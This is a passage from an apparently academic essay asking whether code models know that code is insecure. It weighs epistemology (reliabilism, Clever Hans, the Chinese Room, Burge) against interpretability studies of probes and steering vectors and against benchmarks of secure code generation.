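Reliabilists have tried to accommodate it. Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman isn't justified, because he ought to have reasoned that people don't have such powers and that nothing suggests he is an exception. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several such replies unsuccessful and proposes another, on which a higher-order reason for doubt defeats the belief even though its source is reliable. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that the cases themselves wrongly assume a neat separation between a person's point of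 view and the psychological processes that produce their beliefs. Norman's point of view is hard to imagine, since he is sure where the President is and never asks why.

Whether or not Norman and Truetemp have knowledge, both understand the subject matter. Norman knows what a president is, and Truetemp knows that 104 degrees is hot. But neither has any view of how reliable he is. These cases therefore can't show that a model must understand injection to know that a function is open to it. At most, they show that the model needs some reason to trust its own verdicts. A developer could supply one by putting the model's past error rates for code reviews into the prompt.

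### Clever Hans and the Chinese Room

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught Hans to calculate. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans nearly always got them wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst discovered that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

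No plausible theory implies that Hans knew that three plus four is seven. If the questioner had wrongly expected eight, Hans would have tapped eight times, so he fails Nozick's first condition. But he was extremely good at recognising small human movements, and he may well have known when to stop tapping to get his reward. So a high score can come from recognising something other than the feature the test was meant to measure.

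Machines can do the same. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier was identifying horses partly by a source tag in the corner of many of the horse photographs. A code model could score well on a security test by responding to a function called `login_unsafe` or to a comment such as "fix this later". Researchers can remove the names and comments and see whether the model's verdicts stay the same, a check much like Pfungst's.

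John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) describes a system that would pass every such check. A man who can't read Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he answers by following the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing the man lacks.

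Suppose that someone passes the login function into the room and asks in Chinese whether it is safe, and the man passes back the correct answer, that it is unsafe. On any theory of knowledge that requires belief, he doesn't know that the function is unsafe, however reliable the rulebook is, because he has no belief about it. He doesn't even know that the question was about a function.

A popular reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. But if someone asked this man about the login function in English, he would have nothing to say, while if they asked in Chinese, he would describe the flaw in detail. Searle's answer is weaker than it looks, because one body might contain two sets of abilities like this, one with understanding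 and one without.

The contents of the rulebook also matter. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, in which a huge team of people had stored a sensible reply to everything a questioner might say. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers generally agree it wouldn't be intelligent, because it only looks up answers. They treat "language models are Blockheads" as a hypothesis to test, and argue that models can copy from their training data but can also blend its patterns into something new. If Searle's rulebook were a list of stored verdicts on functions, the room would be a Blockhead. A rulebook that could deal with functions nobody had written before would have to track, step by step, what a database does with `alice' --`. Searle's argument applies equally to both rulebooks, since the man follows either one without understanding it.

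### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa distinguishes two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because the believer is competent. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. A chicken sexer who knows her own record has both. Truetemp has animal knowledge at most, and perhaps not even that, since the competence seems to belong to the surgeon's device.

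This distinction explains why people disagree about Norman, since he might know in one sense but not the other. A model could likewise have animal knowledge that the login function is unsafe if its verdict came from skill at spotting flaws, even if it didn't know how often such verdicts are wrong. The models that guess on half of the questions they can't answer correctly seem weak in reflective knowledge.

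Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" concerns a different gap, between doing something well and understanding it. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding that this will get it more food. A calculating machine adds correctly without knowing what arithmetic is. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) argues that evolution and computing both produce a great deal of such competence. Critics of language models often borrow the phrase, but on Dennett's view comprehension consists of further competences and comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that a competent system either has or lacks. Someone who says that a model is merely competent should therefore be able to name something that it can't do.

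### The argument from missing understanding

The argument that recognition isn't enough for knowledge can now be set out:

1. The model reliably separates insecure code from secure code.
2. It does not grasp what makes code insecure or why that matters.
3. Knowing that code is insecure requires grasping the concept of insecure code.
4. Therefore, the model does not know that code is insecure.

The conclusion depends only on the second and third premises. The first is a concession to the model's defenders, and refuting it would weaken their case by removing the reliabilist's reason for saying that the model knows.

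One way to attack the first premise is to point to false alarms. Many tests can't detect these because they use only flawed code, so figures from real projects are better evidence. In an update on its Glasswing project, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 90.6% were real. This supports the premise for that model, though the figure doesn't measure how many flaws it missed.

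The other objection is that the model might, like the horse Clever Hans, be responding to something that merely tends to accompany flaws. This is a real worry for a small model that sorts textbook examples, and researchers have to settle it by measurement. It is less of a worry for a model that finds flaws in widely used software, where no obvious label or comment marks them.

### Partly grasping a concept

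The third premise is appealing. A toddler who repeats "the login page has an injection flaw" after her mother doesn't know that the page has one, even if her mother is a reliable source. She doesn't understand the words, so she knows at most that her mother said them.

But how much understanding is enough? In a 1979 paper, Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and correctly believes that he has it in his wrists and fingers. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

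Burge argued that the man had a false belief about *arthritis*, even though he misunderstood what arthritis is. If he had been using a private concept that also covered thighs, his belief might have been true, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. So people can think with a concept they only partly understand. They can surely know things with it too, as the man knew he had arthritis in his wrists. A junior programmer who wrongly thinks SQL injection affects only login pages can still know that this login function is vulnerable to it.

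A defender of the argument might reply that the man's partial grasp is enough only because he belongs to a community of speakers. He intends to use "arthritis" as doctors do, and he defers to them when they correct him. A model arguably belongs to no such community. It may accept a correction, but it may also yield to a user who insists on something false, and a correction made in one conversation does not change its weights.

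In a 2024 paper on whether language models' words refer, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a word can refer to something because of its history of use, whatever its present user knows. For example, someone who overhears a mathematician's name and asks who she was has already referred to her. Models learn words from texts in which people used them to talk about things like arthritis and databases, so the models' words may refer to those things too. Hattangadi and Schoubye would object that a speaker also needs the right intentions, and this part of the dispute remains open.

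However, the dispute matters less as models improve. Burge's patient has to defer to his doctor because he is wrong about arthritis, but the doctor does not need to defer to anyone about whether it affects thighs. The reply about communities therefore works best against a model that gets a lot wrong about security.

Understanding also comes in degrees. A beginner may have learned only that pasting a visitor's text into a command is dangerous. A more experienced programmer can explain what the quotation mark does, and a database engineer can describe how the software splits up the command before running it. All three can know equally well that the login function is unsafe. So if knowledge requires understanding, it requires only some minimum. For "insecure", a reasonable minimum might be understanding that the code lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent.

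The conclusion follows only if "grasp" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means what the engineer has, the second premise may be true of many models, but the third is false, because the beginner also knows. If it means only the minimum, which the beginner has, the third premise is plausible, but the second is true only if a model lacks even that.

### Tests of understanding

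To tell whether a model has the minimum or more, we need to know what understanding enables someone to do. In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping how the pieces of a body of information fit together, especially how some explain others. A person could learn a hundred facts about SQL from a list without seeing how any of them relate to the others. Stephen Grimm compares understanding to grasping how one thing depends on another, which shows in the ability to predict what would happen if something changed.

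Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) gives the most detailed list, with six abilities that people have, at least to some degree, if they understand why something is so.

| Ability | With the login function |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | It can take an account of how the quotation mark ends the name early and work out what the two hyphens do |
| Explain the thing in one's own words | It explains the attack without a stock phrase or a stock example |
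| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told that a visitor's text becomes part of the command, it concludes that the function is unsafe |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that an upload page pastes a file name into a system command, it concludes that this page is unsafe too |
| Find the reason, given the conclusion | Told that the function is unsafe, it picks out the line that builds the query |
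| Do the same in a similar case | Told that the upload page is unsafe, it picks out the pasted file name |

Explaining is the easiest of these to fake. Textbooks and websites contain thousands of explanations of SQL injection, and a Blockhead could recite one. Even a model that explains SQL injection well may still write code that is vulnerable to it.

What-if questions are harder to answer without understanding if they depart from the standard example. Suppose someone adds a filter that removes all quotation marks from the visitor's text. This stops the attack on the name field, because the visitor can no longer end the name early. Now suppose another page uses the same filter but looks up orders by number, with no quotation marks around the number in the command. A visitor who enters `1 OR 1=1` can see every order. A model that had only learned to associate quotation marks with danger would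 call the second page safe, while one that understood that the problem is text being treated as a command would see that the filter is useless there.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

There is now considerable evidence that current models pass such tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it said the model searched past fixes for similar bugs that nobody had addressed, and understood some code well enough to know "exactly what input would break it" (both remarks are quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). The first ability is Hills's transfer to similar cases, and the second amounts to answering a what-if question. Anthropic is praising its own product, but anyone can check whether an input breaks a program by running the program on it. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 human-reviewed vulnerabilities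 found with Claude models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects.

Proofs are a more demanding test. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Developers had tested these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program vast numbers of partly random inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing can't show that a program will never crash. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified the proofs.

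Proving that a program never reads past the end of a list typically requires finding a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop, such as "the counter is never larger than the length of the list". The proof then shows that the condition holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it makes the next read safe. This is very close to explaining *why* the program is safe. When a program wasn't safe, trying to prove it safe could expose the reason. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines and says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

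Rocq rejects every faulty proof, but Claude could not find a valid one just by guessing until something passed, because there are far too many possible proofs. Guessing can open a three-digit combination lock, even for someone who doesn't know how locks work, because the lock has only a thousand combinations. Something in the model must therefore lead it to try conditions that are likely to work, and for a particular program that means being sensitive to what makes the program safe.

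The more serious limitation is that Claude didn't have to decide what "safe" meant. Anthropic took the properties from the existing fuzz tests, and they amounted to the program exiting normally. The flawed login function also exits normally when an attacker gets in as Alice. Claude could correctly prove that it never crashes, and the vulnerability would remain. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that AI does much of the proving, the difficult part is choosing what to prove. For the login page, someone has to think of the property "nobody gets in as Alice without Alice's password". A model that understands what insecure code is should be able to come up with it.

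Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) also tests language models on flaws of this kind, in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so finding one requires working out the rule as well as noticing that the program breaks it. Of four ways of using language models for this, the simplest worked best. If the models had lacked any grasp of what the programs were supposed to do, the more elaborate methods should have worked better, because they could have made up for that lack.

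Models don't always apply what they understand, though. Category Labs, which used AI to verify its C++ code, found that leading models often missed bugs in an ordinary review but caught them when constructing proofs, as quoted in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). Like the chemist walking past the suitcase, the models could work out what was wrong but didn't recognise it at first sight, which is the reverse of what the argument describes.

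### Whether the second premise still holds

The first half of the second premise is no longer plausible for the strongest models when the flaws are of common kinds. These models explain such flaws, predict which inputs will trigger them, find similar ones elsewhere, and prove that repaired code is free of them. On the accounts of Kvanvig, Grimm and Hills, a programmer who could do all this would understand what makes code insecure. The premise may still be true of smaller models, and of unusual flaws that even the strongest models cannot adequately explain.

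A follower of Searle could say that no performance shows understanding, but would then have to support the premise with something other than models' mistakes. The Chinese Room provides only an intuition about a man who is one part of the system.

The second half of the premise, that the model doesn't grasp why insecurity matters, is false if it means that the model can't say who would be harmed and how. Models readily explain that an attacker could read Alice's messages or empty her account. The claim may well be true if it means that the model doesn't care, but knowledge doesn't require caring. A security consultant who doesn't care what happens to a client can still know that the client's website is unsafe.

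A model that understands injection may not use that understanding for every verdict. It might call this login function unsafe because of a superficial cue, without working out what the database would do. Experts often take such shortcuts, and the chicken sexer's snap judgements still count as knowledge because they are reliable and she knows what a male chick is. The same would be true of the model's verdict if the cue were reliable, such as the plus signs that join the visitor's text to the command. If the cue were the name `login_unsafe`, the verdict would be correct but would not count as knowledge, just as Hans's correct answers did not show that he knew arithmetic.

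## What code models register about security flaws

Researchers can test what a model registers about a flaw in a program by comparing its activations before and after someone repairs only the flaw. Researchers who don't work for the model's developer can do this only if they can download its weights. They have mostly studied small models, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

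### A shared direction in eight models

Melo and colleagues ran pairs of C programs through eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion weights. Their main collection has 1,618 pairs, each showing a program before and after a real security fix. Two other collections, with 423 and 4,101 pairs, gave similar results.

One set of probes was used to distinguish types of flaw, such as injection and memory errors, in flawed programs only. Their median AUROC was 0.877. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen program of one type scores higher than a randomly chosen program of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For probes used to separate flawed programs from safe ones, the best AUROC was 0.648.

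The higher figure is weak evidence that the models register flaws. The flawed and repaired versions of the login function both send SQL commands to a database, so a probe could label either one "injection" just by detecting what the code is for. The probes for flaw types were never given a repaired program, so their results could not reveal this mistake.

Melo and colleagues then looked for a direction that runs from safe code towards flawed code. They reversed the subtraction used for a steering vector, subtracting the safe average from the flawed one, and scaled the result, *d*, to length 1. A program with activations *a* gets the score *a* · *d*, its position along this direction. They computed *d* from some of the pairs and scored the others. The flawed version scored higher than its repaired version in 87–88% of pairs. Averages for groups of models were slightly lower, between 83% and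 86%.

A direction computed from one type of flaw also worked on others. A direction computed from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, correctly ordered 84% of the pairs in which the flaw was an information leak. Accuracy was lower for injection flaws, at 70–75% of pairs. The flaw in the login function is an injection flaw, so it is of the type that shares least with the others.

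### Six programs on a line

It may seem odd that one direction can order nearly nine pairs in ten and still be poor at telling flawed programs from safe ones. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Program | Score of safe version | Score of flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Login function | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Upload form | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Image viewer | 8.0 | 8.7 |

The flawed version scores higher in every row, so all three pairs are in the right order. To calculate AUROC, we compare each flawed program with each safe one, which gives nine comparisons. The flawed login function outscores only its own safe version, the flawed upload form outscores two safe programs, and the flawed image viewer outscores all three. The flawed program scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

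A cut-off does no better, since none classifies more than four of the six programs correctly. If we call everything above 2.3 flawed, we catch all three flawed programs but also wrongly flag the safe upload form and the safe image viewer. If we raise the cut-off to 8.3, we clear all the safe programs but miss two of the flawed ones.

The flaw adds only about half a point to a program's score, while programs differ by three points for reasons unrelated to security. A single program's score is therefore not enough to tell whether it contains the flaw.

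### Riskier or unsafe?

Melo and colleagues describe the signal in their models as relational, meaning that it compares one program with another, rather than categorical, which would mean that it marks a single program as flawed or safe. Knowing which of two programs is riskier isn't enough to know whether either is safe. For example, a login function that writes every password to a log is unsafe, even though it is safer than one that does this and also allows injection.

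The eight models may not know even the comparison. Melo and colleagues ran each program through a model separately and did the subtraction themselves. A model reading the flawed login function has no access to the activations it would have had for the repaired one, so it can't use the difference between them.

Wendlinger and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model itself compares the security of two programs. They put the secure and insecure versions of a program into one prompt, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, then added one of the two letters as the answer and recorded the activations on that letter. In layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for secure answers were clearly separate from those for insecure ones. Each letter stood for the secure version about half the time, so the letter alone could not have produced this difference, and the model must have drawn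 on the two programs. Steering at layers 13 to 15 also changed which version the model chose.

This is a better reason to say that a model knows which of two programs is riskier. But the pairs came from a synthetic collection, and their flaws may have been easier to spot than those in the real projects Melo and colleagues used.

A relational signal can be useful when both versions of the code are available. Melo and colleagues suggest using it in code review, where every proposed change comes with the old code. If a programmer replaced the placeholders in the login function with pasted text, a tool could warn that the change had moved the activations in the risky direction. Someone with only the finished function would need a categorical signal, and the one Melo and colleagues found was weak.

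That weakness may be partly due to the method. Melo and colleagues used linear probes, which can only compute a fixed weighted sum of activations. A small neural network trained on the same activations did no better, with a best AUROC of 0.635 to 0.644. But they leave open whether a more powerful classifier would do better, or whether more of a categorical signal would appear if the prompt explained what to look for.

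### What else differs within a pair

In data from security fixes, the flawed version is always the older one. The direction could therefore partly reflect what programmers do whenever they revise code, such as tidying it up. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, but to test it they would need pairs in which programmers reorganised the code without changing its security, and such pairs are scarce for C. The closest collection they mention, for C++, has 16 examples.

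The probes might also be relying on length, since the flawed programs in the main collection were 20% longer on average. Melo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that length could predict and retrained the probes. Each model's best AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.66, so they conclude that the signal isn't entirely due to length.

This check is more convincing for single programs than for pairs. In the invented example, a difference of half a point put every pair in order but hardly helped to classify single programs. A small effect of length could do the same, and removing it might lower the share of correctly ordered pairs without changing AUROC much. The 87–88% is the more impressive result, but a slight, consistent difference between old and new code could also produce it more easily than the other.

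### When a probe does better than a question

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) compared probes with the models' own answers. They described a type of flaw in the prompt, showed two flawed and two safe examples, and asked whether another program had the flaw. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for writing code, was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Linear probes trained on the same model's activations were right 76–79% of the time.

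Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned precise information about vulnerabilities that prompting fails to bring out. But the comparison favours the probes, because each learned from roughly 50 to 150 labelled programs, while the prompt contained only four. The probes also benefited from the examples in the prompt, since their accuracy fell to 68% when the model received only the code. The test sets seem to have been tiny, as the published scores for each type of flaw are consistent with a test set of ten programs.

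This result conflicts less with Melo and colleagues' than it appears to, because Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of nine types of flaw. Narrowing the task removes some of the differences between programs that hide the effect of the flaw. In the invented example, a probe that dealt only with login functions could set its cut-off at 2.3 and classify both versions correctly.

Yu and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model as it wrote. They added a correction whenever a probe signalled a particular type of flaw, weakening the correction as the program grew longer. The share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 76.8% to 85.7%, and the model also did slightly better on ordinary programming problems. The 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained only about one percentage point each.

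If these corrections represented security, applying their opposites should make code less secure, but this mostly had little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of secure programs fell no lower than 75.5%, and with one method it rose to 80.4%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the corrections for different flaws partly cancelled each other out when applied together. By contrast, Wendlinger and colleagues, who used a single direction, found it easier to push a model towards insecure choices than towards secure ones.

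### The last layer

A model predicts the next token from its last layer's activations. If information about a flaw is clear in the middle layers but faint in the last, this might explain why the model writes the flaw anyway.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, trained a probe on every layer of five code models. In four of them, the probe's confidence peaked well before the last layer and then fell. It dropped from 0.89 at layer 9 to 0.33 at the last layer in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and from 0.80 to 0.55 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but was still 0.86 at the last layer in Seed-Coder-8B. In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, confidence was highest at the last layer.

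*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026), which named the problem, starts from the observation that a model can write a security flaw and then explain it when asked. According to the paper, the model registers the risky pattern in its early layers, but the signal goes unused in the middle layers. In the last layer, the pressure to produce fluent text in the expected format outweighs it. Adding a steering vector for each type of flaw reduced insecure code by up to 74%.

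Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, trained probes on safe and flawed Python code that Llama 3.1 8B had written. The layer where the probes did best depended on the type of flaw. For four types, it was somewhere in layers 9 to 11. For a fifth, in which a program fails to check the certificate that proves a website's identity, it was the last layer.

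| Study | Where the signal is strongest | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Nearly constant from layer 3 to layer 23 | Correctly ordered pairs fall to 70% |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Clear at layer 15 of 32, but not at 5 or 25 | Steering has little effect in late layers |
| Huang and colleagues | Before the end in four models of five | Weaker in those four |
| Yu and colleagues | The last block | Best place to steer from |
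| Sandoval | Present from the early layers | Loses to the demands of format |
| Yan and Yao | Layers 9 to 11 for four types of flaw | Strongest for certificate checks |

Most of these studies find that a probe can read the signal well before the output, and several find that it fades at the end. Their results differ on the early layers and on whether the fading is general. Melo and colleagues stopped at layer 27, the last layer in only two of their eight models. One of those two is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the exception in Huang and colleagues' study. Melo and colleagues' probes did worse at its last layer (AUROC 0.585) than at any of the other six layers tested. The two studies used different programs and measures, so the contradiction may not come from the model.

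Some fading is expected when a model reads finished code. After the final line of the login function, the next token is probably a blank line whether or not the function is flawed, so information about the flaw doesn't help the last layer predict it. But when the model is writing the query and is about to produce either a placeholder or the visitor's text, the last layer has to contain whatever decides between the two. A signal that fades when the model reads a finished program may therefore be strong when the model is writing the query.

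For the same reason, the success of steering doesn't establish Sandoval's explanation. The last layer is one step from the output, so a strong enough intervention there could change what the model writes regardless of what caused the flaw. Hase and colleagues similarly found that they could edit facts in layers where the facts did not seem to be stored. Sandoval leaves open whether the failure occurs in a single layer in other models and at other sizes.

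A simpler explanation is that models reproduce vulnerable patterns they have learned, whether or not they also have a competing signal against them. *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* reports that models learn such patterns and use them while generating code, for example by pasting the visitor's text into a query. Sandoval's account implies that the model also carries a signal against doing this, and that strengthening the signal would be enough to prevent the flaw. If the simpler explanation is right, the pattern itself has to be suppressed.

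### What steering adds

Yan and Yao measured how closely the information a probe can read from a model matches the information the model uses. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads, small units that move information between tokens. They trained a probe on every head and selected the 256 heads whose probes did best. Then they switched these heads off one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed.

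A probe's accuracy on a head was almost unrelated to how influential that head was, with correlations between -0.072 and 0.072. For each type of flaw, the most influential of the 256 heads ranked 64th or lower by probe accuracy.

The choice of heads made a large difference when steering against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker plant a program in a page that other people visit. Without steering, 54.9% of the model's programs had the flaw. Steering the heads that probes read best reduced the share to 52.9%, while steering the most influential heads reduced it to 17.6%. For unsafe deserialization, in which loading stored data can run an attacker's code, the two choices gave similar results, reducing the share from 64.7% to 23.5% and 19.6%.

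Neither had much effect on path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder. Probes could detect the flaw from the activations of whole layers, but Yan and Yao found no heads through which this information had much effect on the code. Steering the most influential heads prevented only about four flawed programs out of 70, and far fewer of the programs worked afterward.

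Making code safer often made it less likely to work. Yan and Yao reduced this problem by adding a second vector, for correctness, to a different set of heads. With both vectors, unsafe deserialization disappeared from the test programs, and the share of programs judged correct rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. These figures are optimistic because they chose the settings that did best on the same test questions. When they chose the settings on separate data, the combined score for safety and correctness still improved for four of the five types.

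Steering may work without reproducing what happens in the model when nobody interferes. Yan and Yao also gave the model a written list of pitfalls to avoid, which made most types of flaw less common. The list shifted the activations almost at right angles to the steering vector. There must therefore be more than one way to get safe code out of the model, and adding the vector may not change the activations in the same way as asking the model to be careful.

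It is also unclear what the vectors represent. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) studied code that misuses cryptographic functions and found that, in all five models it tested, a single direction made generated programs more secure across several kinds of misuse. This fits Melo and colleagues' finding that a direction learned from one type of flaw partly works for others. Such a direction might represent security or something broader, such as careful programming. Wendlinger and colleagues compared their security direction with one for code that works correctly. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.44 in a DeepSeek model, so what the direction represents may differ between models.

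Surface features can account for some of the improvements. Huang and colleagues' system counts the tokens in safe and in flawed training programs and adjusts each token's probability accordingly. In one example, it makes the model less likely to write the `f` that opens an f-string. This would help with the login function, but most f-strings are harmless. Without these adjustments, the specially trained Seed-Coder-8B produced secure, working programs 61.5% of the time, about as often as the original model. With them, it did so 80.7% of the time.

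Yan and Yao used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known patterns of vulnerability, both to label their training examples and to count the flaws that remained after steering. Their vectors may partly represent the patterns CodeQL detects, in which case steering could make some flaws undetectable to CodeQL without removing them.

### Before the first line of code

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) avoid two of these limitations, small models and paired programs, in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. They made tiny changes, such as replacing one character, to the prompts of three code models with 30 to 70 billion weights. They then tested whether the resulting code worked and whether it was secure. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description of a function for unpacking archives, DeepSeek-Coder 33B left out the check that stops an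 archive from writing files outside the chosen folder.

Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. Average AUROC was 0.753 for flaws that arise from missing checks on input, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on a single choice, such as a weak algorithm. Because the probes predicted the two properties together, some of their success may come from detecting programs that would not work.

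Even if a probe predicted the result perfectly, that would not show that the model had registered a flaw. In these experiments the same prompt nearly always led to the same result, so the activations for the prompt largely determined what the model would write. A probe should therefore be able to predict something about the result from those activations.

If the signal concerned the flaw itself, it should also appear when the model reads the same flaw in someone else's program. Researchers could test this by training a probe on prompts, as Sternfeld and colleagues did, and using it on finished programs like those Melo and colleagues collected.

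## Knowing a security rule and following it

A model can advise a developer to use placeholders in every database query and then paste the visitor's text into the next query it writes. Gilbert Ryle described a similar case in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which a boy can recite the rules of chess but can't make the moves they require. Ryle held that this boy doesn't know how to play, but that a boy who normally makes permitted moves does, even if he can't state any of the rules.

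Ryle also argued that know-how can't consist in consulting rules. A person can choose well or badly which rule to consult and when. If choosing well meant consulting another rule, that rule would have to be chosen well too, and so on, so nobody would ever act. Likewise, a model that could state every security rule would still have to pick out the one that applies to this login function.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. On their account, people know how to ride a bicycle if they know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. They must also think of it practically, as something to do and not just as a diagram in a manual. Know-how can outlast ability on this account, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

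On either view, a model can know how to write a safe query and still write an unsafe one. Ryle holds that people keep an ability when they don't use it, and Stanley and Williamson hold that failing to act doesn't cancel the knowledge. To explain the flawed login function, we therefore need to find out whether the model can write the safe version, how often it does, and what determines whether it does.

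### High marks and flawed programs

Patir and colleagues tested four models on both security rules and code. The models were GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, Qwen2.5-14B and two versions of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned for security. In one of the 6,382 questions, a website shows a visitor someone else's profile without checking permissions, and the model has to choose whether the cause is unfiltered input or a missing authorization check.

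All four scored between 93.7% and 96.5% on rules from OWASP, which publishes web security guidance. They scored between 86% and 91% on rules for C and C++, and did worst on questions about why breaking a rule causes a flaw. A human checker agreed with the answer key on 93 of 100 sampled questions, so scores in the mid-90s are about as high as the test can measure.

The models then wrote programs for CWEval, which has 119 small tasks, and BaxBench, which has 392 tasks, each a whole web application. Both benchmarks run ordinary tests on each program and then attack it.

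| Model and tasks | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, small tasks | 68.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, web applications | 12.8% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, small tasks | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, web applications | 52.6% | 34.2% | 65.0% |

Patir and colleagues define the knowledge-actuation gap as the score on the questions minus the share of programs that both work and are secure. The gap averages 47.9 points on the small tasks and 72.9 on the web applications.

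These figures exaggerate the failure to apply security rules. Of the web applications that GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote, 47.4% didn't work, and only 18.4% worked but were insecure. Most of its gap therefore comes from difficulty in building web applications. The scores on the questions are also inflated, because many questions have only two possible answers, and a model that knew 80% of those and guessed the rest would score 90%. The last column of the table is a fairer measure, and it still shows that models with high scores on the questions often write working programs that an attacker can break into.

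Models that did better on the questions also tended to write better code. Across ten models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.71 on the small tasks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But nine of the ten scored between 88% and 92% on the questions, and leaving out the tenth, CodeLlama-13B, which scored 74%, lowers the correlation to about 0.60. Models with nearly equal scores on the questions also differed widely in their code. Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.6% and GPT-5-Nano 90.5%, but 41.2% of Qwen2.5-14B's small programs worked and were secure, compared with 58.8% of GPT-5-Nano's.

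Access to tools made more difference than higher scores. When Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini access to files and a command line, the share of its small programs that worked and were secure rose from 60.5% to 91.6%. Since the weights were the same and nobody told the model about the attacks its programs would face, it must already have been able to write most of those programs safely.

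### Following the rule and stopping the attack

Code can follow a security rule and still be open to attack, or ignore the rule and be safe. Patir and colleagues therefore sorted working programs by two questions: does the code apply the relevant rule, and does the attack fail? Applied to the login function, the four outcomes would look like this:

| Outcome | Rule applied? | Attack fails? | Example |
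|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | Yes | Yes | The query uses placeholders |
| Secure by other means | No | Yes | The web framework rejects any name containing a quotation mark |
| Compliant but vulnerable | Yes | No | The function validates the name by checking its length, then pastes it in |
| Rule not applied | No | No | The function pastes the name in unchecked |

Principled success was the most common outcome, especially for SQL injection, which has one well-known remedy. There were 1,100 programs that were secure without following the expected rule, and 287 that followed it but were still insecure. Some of these programs may be misclassified, because language models judged whether the code applied each rule, and their overall verdicts matched a human's about 82% of the time.

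One of the security-tuned models wrote code that followed the rule but was still vulnerable. The code had to put a visitor's text into an HTTP response header, where a line break lets an attacker add headers of their own. The model validated the text by checking that its characters were valid in a standard encoding, but line breaks are valid too, so the check let them through. A programmer who made this mistake would know the rule "validate input" without understanding what the validation was for, so more reminders of the rule wouldn't help.

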